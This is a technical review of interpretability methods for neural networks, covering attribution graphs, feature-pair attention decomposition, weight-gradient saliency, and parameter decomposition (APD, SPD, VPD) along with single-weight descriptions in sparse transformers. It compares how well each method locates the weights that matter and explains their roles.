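Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

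One example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with the idea that edits override old information. In the original GPT-2 XL, a logit-lens reading of "Elon Musk was born in" first ranks "South" (for South Africa) highest in layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranks highest in layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the birthplace in the model's usual recall process, one would expect "Germany" to emerge at about the same depth as "South" had. This is a single prompt, and the logit lens can be misleading in early layers, but the example illustrates why a changed answer doesn't prove that the old information is gone.

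### Attribution graphs

A score for a neuron or a layer doesn't show how the parts work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to describe these interactions for a single output. They studied an 18-layer transformer and the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Because many neurons don't stand for any single thing, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are called features, and training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. This makes them easier to label, for example as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

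$$a^{m}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(x^{m}W_{\text{enc}}^{m}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{m\le l}a^{m}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{m\to l}$$

Here $x^m$ is the residual stream at layer $m$, $a^m$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ approximates the MLP output at layer $l$. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The test prompts were ones where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicted the same token as the original on half of them.

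For a particular prompt, the researchers add the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation to the replacement model, so that its final output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold the attention fractions and the normalization divisors at the values they had on that prompt. Because the match is built in, it doesn't show that the replacement model reaches the answer in the same way as the original.

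With these quantities fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU. The graph also contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors in the imitation. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops there. For a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

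Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take absolute values and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. As in attention rollout, they then multiply these shares along each path and add up the paths. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence between all pairs of nodes is

$$N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

Dropping the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behavior it explains.

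#### Checking a graph

The 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph contains two main routes. "Plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, while "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features lowered the logit for "basketball" a lot but affected the other group much less, as expected of parallel routes.

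In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

The case studies were also favorable to the graphs in two ways. The researchers kept attention fixed during the interventions, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. So the evidence supports the broad routes better than it supports the exact numbers on the edges.

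Anthropic has released open-source tools for making attribution graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### What an edge owes to the weights and to the input

The activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt, but the connection strength $w_{s\to t}$ does too. When two features are at the same position, the source can reach the target directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. The strength of the direct route is the virtual weight

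$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{l}W_{\text{dec},s}^{\to l}\Big)\cdot W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where the sum covers everything the source writes before the target reads the stream. This number is the same for every prompt. The strength of a route through a head also depends on how much attention the head pays on that prompt.

In this invented example, the same two features interact on two prompts, and normalization plays no part.

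| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | trained weights |
| Strength through one head with full attention | 2 | 2 | trained weights |
| Attention fraction | 0.25 | 0.5 | prompt |
| Activation of the source feature | 2 | 1 | prompt |
| Edge | $2\times(1.5+0.5)=4$ | $1\times(1.5+1)=2.5$ | both |

Among these trained weights, the head's matrices belong to the original model, but the features' encoder and decoder vectors come from the transcoder. An edge between two features therefore doesn't identify any entries in the model's own $W_{\text{in}}$ or $W_{\text{out}}$.

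Virtual weights might still reveal general rules, because they don't change with the prompt. The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights using how often features are active together:

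$$V'_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

A virtual weight of 10 between features that never occur together becomes zero, while a weight of 0.5 with a factor of 4 becomes 2. More of the top connections made sense after this change. However, the new ranking depends heavily on the text used to measure activations, so it reflects the data as well as the weights. It also misses inhibition, since a feature that always keeps another inactive never occurs together with it.

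Arithmetic gave clearer results. Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections then made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36+59", the model answered 98 instead of 95. These connections describe how parts of the replacement model behave across many inputs, not just on one prompt.

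### Why a head attends where it does

Holding attention fixed can leave out the most interesting step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If the residual stream at the query position is a sum of feature vectors $f_s$ with activations $a_s$, and the stream at the key position is a similar sum over $t$, then

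$$q\cdot k=\sum_{s,t}a_s\,a_t\,\big(f_s\,W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}f_t^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

plus terms for biases and errors. (Rotary encoding and normalization require adjustments.) The part in brackets comes from the weights and the feature vectors, and the activations come from the prompt. A separate calculation shows how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

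To keep the calculation manageable, Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at each layer instead of transcoder features. As a result, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied. The method also explains each attention score separately and doesn't automatically identify why competing words received less attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space shared by queries and keys into small, interpretable components. Attention is high when features in the query and key align within these components.

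### The grade of transparency each method reaches

The results of all these methods depend on the model's weights, because they come from running the trained model or from its gradients. The methods differ in how well they show which weights matter and what those weights do.

| Method | Location | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | The rows and columns of a few neurons that contribute to an answer | Weak evidence, from the texts that activate the neurons |
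| Causal tracing | Only indirectly, through layers and positions whose activations carry a fact | None |
| Editing tests and weight gradients | A layer where a change works, which need not hold the original fact | None |
| Attribution graphs | Weights in the replacement model and routes through the original attention heads | Partial, and clearest for arithmetic |
| Attention scores split by feature pairs | The query and key matrices of particular heads | Partial, mostly for the prompts studied |

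Knowledge neurons come closest to identifying individual weights in the original MLPs, but those weights often do not control the model's answer. Attribution graphs explain much more about how an answer arises, but they require replacing the MLPs with a network that has different weights. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this trade-off by dividing up the model's own weights.

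## Explaining the weights themselves

The backward pass used to score words can also score weights. For parameters, the exact counterpart of gradient times input is weight times gradient. We can conclude little from this score, as a network with a single weight shows.

### One product, credited twice

The network computes $z=wx$ and then $y=3z$. With $x=2$ and $w=0.5$, $z$ is 1 and the output is 3. The backward pass gives

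$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=3w=1.5,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w}=3x=6$$

so input times gradient is $2\times1.5=3$ and weight times gradient is $0.5\times6=3$. These aren't two separate contributions, which would add up to 6. Both scores are the product $3wx$, credited once to the input and once to the weight. An input of 4 and a weight of 0.25 would give the same two scores. A score on the input therefore doesn't isolate the weight's share of the output, and neither does the weight's own score.

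Each additional layer repeats the same total. If the 3 is the weight of a second layer, its weight times gradient is also $3\times1=3$. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves a general version for ReLU networks and some similar ones. If a set of weights completely separates the inputs from the outputs, as one whole layer does, then weight times gradient summed over that set equals input times gradient summed over the inputs, leaving biases aside. Each layer's total accounts for the entire output, so the totals can't show which layer contributed most.

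The scores can still rank weights within a layer, and researchers continue to build on them. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) combines weights with their gradients to find the parameters that most influence a language model.

The gradient alone measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If $w$ were zero, its gradient would still be 6. This makes the gradient useful to someone who wants to repair a model.

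### Parameter-space saliency

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) uses weight gradients to trace the mistakes of image classifiers. For an image with a known label, a weight's saliency is the absolute value of the loss gradient with respect to that weight. The paper averages saliency over each convolutional filter, a group of weights that tends to specialize in one pattern, such as a texture.

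Filters in early layers had large averages on nearly every image, so a raw ranking would mostly list those. To find filters that were unusually salient for one image, Levin and colleagues standardized each filter's average $\bar s_k$:

$$\hat s_k=\frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over a validation set. A filter that usually averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005, gets a score of 4 if its average on this image is 0.04.

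They tested the scores on images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered the model's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off around 30 corrected 12% of the mistakes, and beyond that point the damage to useful filters began to outweigh the benefit. Images with similar saliency profiles often shared a reason for the mistake. In one group, the model had confused beagles with basset hounds in photos that were taken from above or didn't show the dog's legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds.

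The method identifies which filters matter, and comparing their profiles hints at what they do. But it explains errors much better than correct answers. When a model choosing between two classes gives the right one a probability of 0.99, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the difference between the logits is only 0.01. Every weight then gets a score near zero, including the weights that produced the right answer. Levin and colleagues also worked only with convolutional networks, where weights group naturally into filters, and a transformer's matrices have no equally convenient grouping.

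### From attribution to decomposition

Choosing the unit of analysis is a separate problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural global parts of a network because they describe one unit's direct effect on another in every context. It also notes the well-known obstacle that neurons can contribute to several features.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed learning the units instead, using attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of component vectors. The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible. A model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one component. Removing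 that component should change the model's output only on prompts that use this fact.

APD used gradients with respect to the weights to score how much each whole component mattered for a given input. It kept the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. This recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. However, every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers chose to keep.

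Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradient scores, arguing that such scores often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Their version, SPD, removes components by random amounts and trains a predictor of which removals are harmless. It also uses much smaller components. The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from the interpretability company Goodfire, searches for the most damaging removals instead of relying on random ones.

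### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c v_c^{\mathsf T}u_c,\qquad xW\approx\sum_c (x\cdot v_c)\,u_c$$

A subcomponent reads how far the activation $x$ points in the direction $v_c$ and writes that amount of the vector $u_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

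For the input $(1,1)$, the first subcomponent computes 2 and the second computes 0, so the output is $(2,0)$ and removing the second subcomponent wouldn't change it. A search for unused individual weights would miss this, because all four entries of the matrix multiply a nonzero input. Unlike a split into single entries, the split into subcomponents also remains valid when someone changes the arbitrary coordinates inside an attention head.

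A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Any difference between their sum and the original matrix goes into a remainder, which training keeps small.

A second network then takes the model's activations and predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. Training penalizes high values, with a larger penalty for subcomponents that are often important, which makes VPD less likely to merge unrelated mechanisms.

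To check these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,v_c^{\mathsf T}u_c,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

Masks must leave a subcomponent with an importance of 1 intact, but they may keep, shrink or remove one with an importance of 0. They also apply to the remainder, which always counts as unimportant. The model's predictions should hardly change whichever masks are used. There are too many masks to try them all, so training uses random masks together with masks optimized to change the predictions as much as possible.

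VPD's rule is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 2 to a logit and B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so under a simpler test both might count as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 2, so VPD has to treat both as important. The rule also excludes a useless kind of decomposition, a lookup table with a separate component for each training text. Such a table could reproduce every output without resembling the network, but its components would interfere with one another when several were switched on together.

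### What VPD found in a small language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer model. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the method used 9,972. An average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model had a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The subcomponents with an importance above zero reproduce the original model's ordinary behavior only roughly. Keeping only those raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

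Many subcomponents had a recognizable role, even in attention, where each one usually spans several heads. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Their weights interact strongly in one head and weakly in another, and together they detect phrases such as "it is". The query subcomponent also responds in "she is", but it is usually unimportant there because there is no matching key. The pair is a crude detector because it can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of this account comes from multiplying the model's weights and could not be obtained from scores for input words.

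#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with VPD's subcomponents and then with two kinds of transcoder. VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison, because they had trained it to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they weren't trained on.

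The researchers also gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after they discarded importances below 0.1. VPD's clearest advantage was stability. The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas larger transcoders kept dividing features into narrower ones.

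#### Doubts about small subnetworks

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a single prediction by searching for the subcomponents that the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". They ran the search once with adversarial masks and once without.

| Probability of "her" | Original model | 150 subcomponents (adversarial search) | 6 subcomponents (simple search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks equal to the importances | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.895 |
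| Adversarial masks | – | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next position through attention in layer 3, and the other two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. Removing one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so this explanation is partly right. But the six do better than the whole model, which suggests that the search also removed parts that promote other words.

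A prompt with an unclosed bracket, "< u , v", gives stronger evidence. Removing layer 1's attention output at the last position from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the traced subnetwork, the same removal was just as destructive with adversarial masks, but with simple masks the probability stayed near 1. Using only simple masks would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that this attention didn't matter.

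Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects a large share of the research that identifies subnetworks, because that research doesn't search for the most damaging removals. They tested only a few prompts in one small model, so it's unclear how common the problem is elsewhere. Failing the adversarial test also doesn't by itself prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Their own decomposition holds up reasonably well after 20 steps of adversarial search, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but after 160 steps the divergence is 25. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs, since a strong enough search can exploit harmless noise in unused parts.

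#### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent's role is clear, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked one that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction so that it promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says this demonstrates that VPD "identifies real computational machinery within models".

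The full paper is more cautious and calls the example cherry-picked. Fine-tuning a small addition to the same matrix on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning did better on nearby words but worse on other text. A hand edit might therefore be most useful when training examples are scarce.

### Limits and outside tests

The paths between subcomponents are still measured with gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply a source's activation by its importance and by the slope of the target, blocking routes through other subcomponents. Like attribution patching, these scores can therefore miss an effect through saturated attention. The researchers note that the resulting graph shows how strongly parts influenced each other but can't compute the output, so it doesn't fully explain the algorithm. They also lack a good measure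 of simplicity. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether $x\cdot v_c$ was positive or negative.

The largest open question is whether VPD works on bigger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. They used an odd-one-out test in which random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They also removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect a chosen feature and measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature, compared with removing random subcomponents.

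| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Confinement relative to random, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Confinement relative to random, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents scored no better than chance on interpretability, even when Cao and colleagues ignored weak importances. They suggest that a signal from the final output is too indirect to train parts deep inside a large network. But adding a local signal to VPD raised its scores on those models to only 25% and 24%, so the indirect signal can't be the whole explanation.

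The results are a serious warning, but they come from a rival method's developers and cover only single matrices, whereas Goodfire decomposed a whole model. ASPD also has a looser goal. It ties each component to a feature of the residual stream and trains the active components to reproduce the matrix's output on real text. It omits VPD's parameter and ablation losses, which Cao and colleagues found had mixed or negative effects. ASPD is therefore more like a transcoder, and its components are less clearly parts of the original weights.

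### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided learned components altogether. Their July 2026 study, the source of the `import` example, tries to describe when a single entry of an MLP matrix matters:

1. The software sets the weight to zero and records how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the passages with the largest changes and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.
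3. The software scores each function by keeping the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false.
4. It tests the best function on text that the language model never saw.

Let $L_0$ be the model's loss with the weight in place, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without it, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight stays only where function $f$ is true. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

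Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and keeping it only where $f$ is true lowers the loss to 2.3401. The recovery is 0.75. If keeping it everywhere else gives 2.3403, the recovery for the opposite condition is 0.25. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75 and the second is at most 0.25. It must also apply to at most half of the text, which excludes descriptions that succeed by covering almost everything. A random description can't score much above 0.5 under these rules.

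The strictest version repeats the test on ten more pieces of text and counts a weight only if its average score reliably holds up.

| Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
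| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates differ greatly between columns. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on a single new text. The later abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The choice of language model also shifts the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though sparse models had higher rates than dense ones with all four language models the researchers tried.

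Individual weights can show detail that a neuron's activation does not. One neuron in the stories model appears to detect speech verbs. Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", three lower its activation for "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation.

Explaining some weights requires more context than one token. For a weight that helps the Python model close quotation marks, the best function that used only the current token scored $-0.98$, while the best one with access to the eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Such functions would still fail to describe weights that depend on meaning or on distant text. The held-out text also resembled the training text, so nobody knows whether the descriptions would hold for unfamiliar text.

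The good results depend on an unusual kind of model, in which most weights are forced to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which introduced the Python model, found that this makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that such models remain hard to scale up.

### Location, role and cost

For "The princess lost her crown", an input attribution might give high scores to "princess" and "lost". VPD also identifies the directions in particular matrices that carry information from "princess" to the next position, and researchers can test those directions by editing them. None of the methods below can provide information about the weights of an ordinary large model using little compute.

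| Method | Location | Role | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None | None | One forward and one backward pass |
| Parameter-space saliency | Filters to which an error is sensitive | A hint, from images with similar profiles | One backward pass per image, including those in the validation set |
| VPD | Directions in the original matrices, for each token | Partial, with some checks by removal and editing | Training a decomposition of the model, then a separate search for each prediction traced |
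| Single-weight descriptions | Individual weights and the tokens where they matter | When a weight matters, not what it computes | 100 candidate descriptions per weight, each with two test runs |

VPD does most of its computation before the first explanation, and later prompts can reuse the same subcomponents. Describing weights individually takes more computation with each additional weight. A sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so describing them all takes millions of candidate functions. For Pythia-70m, the same effort per weight would yield about four reliable descriptions for every thousand weights.
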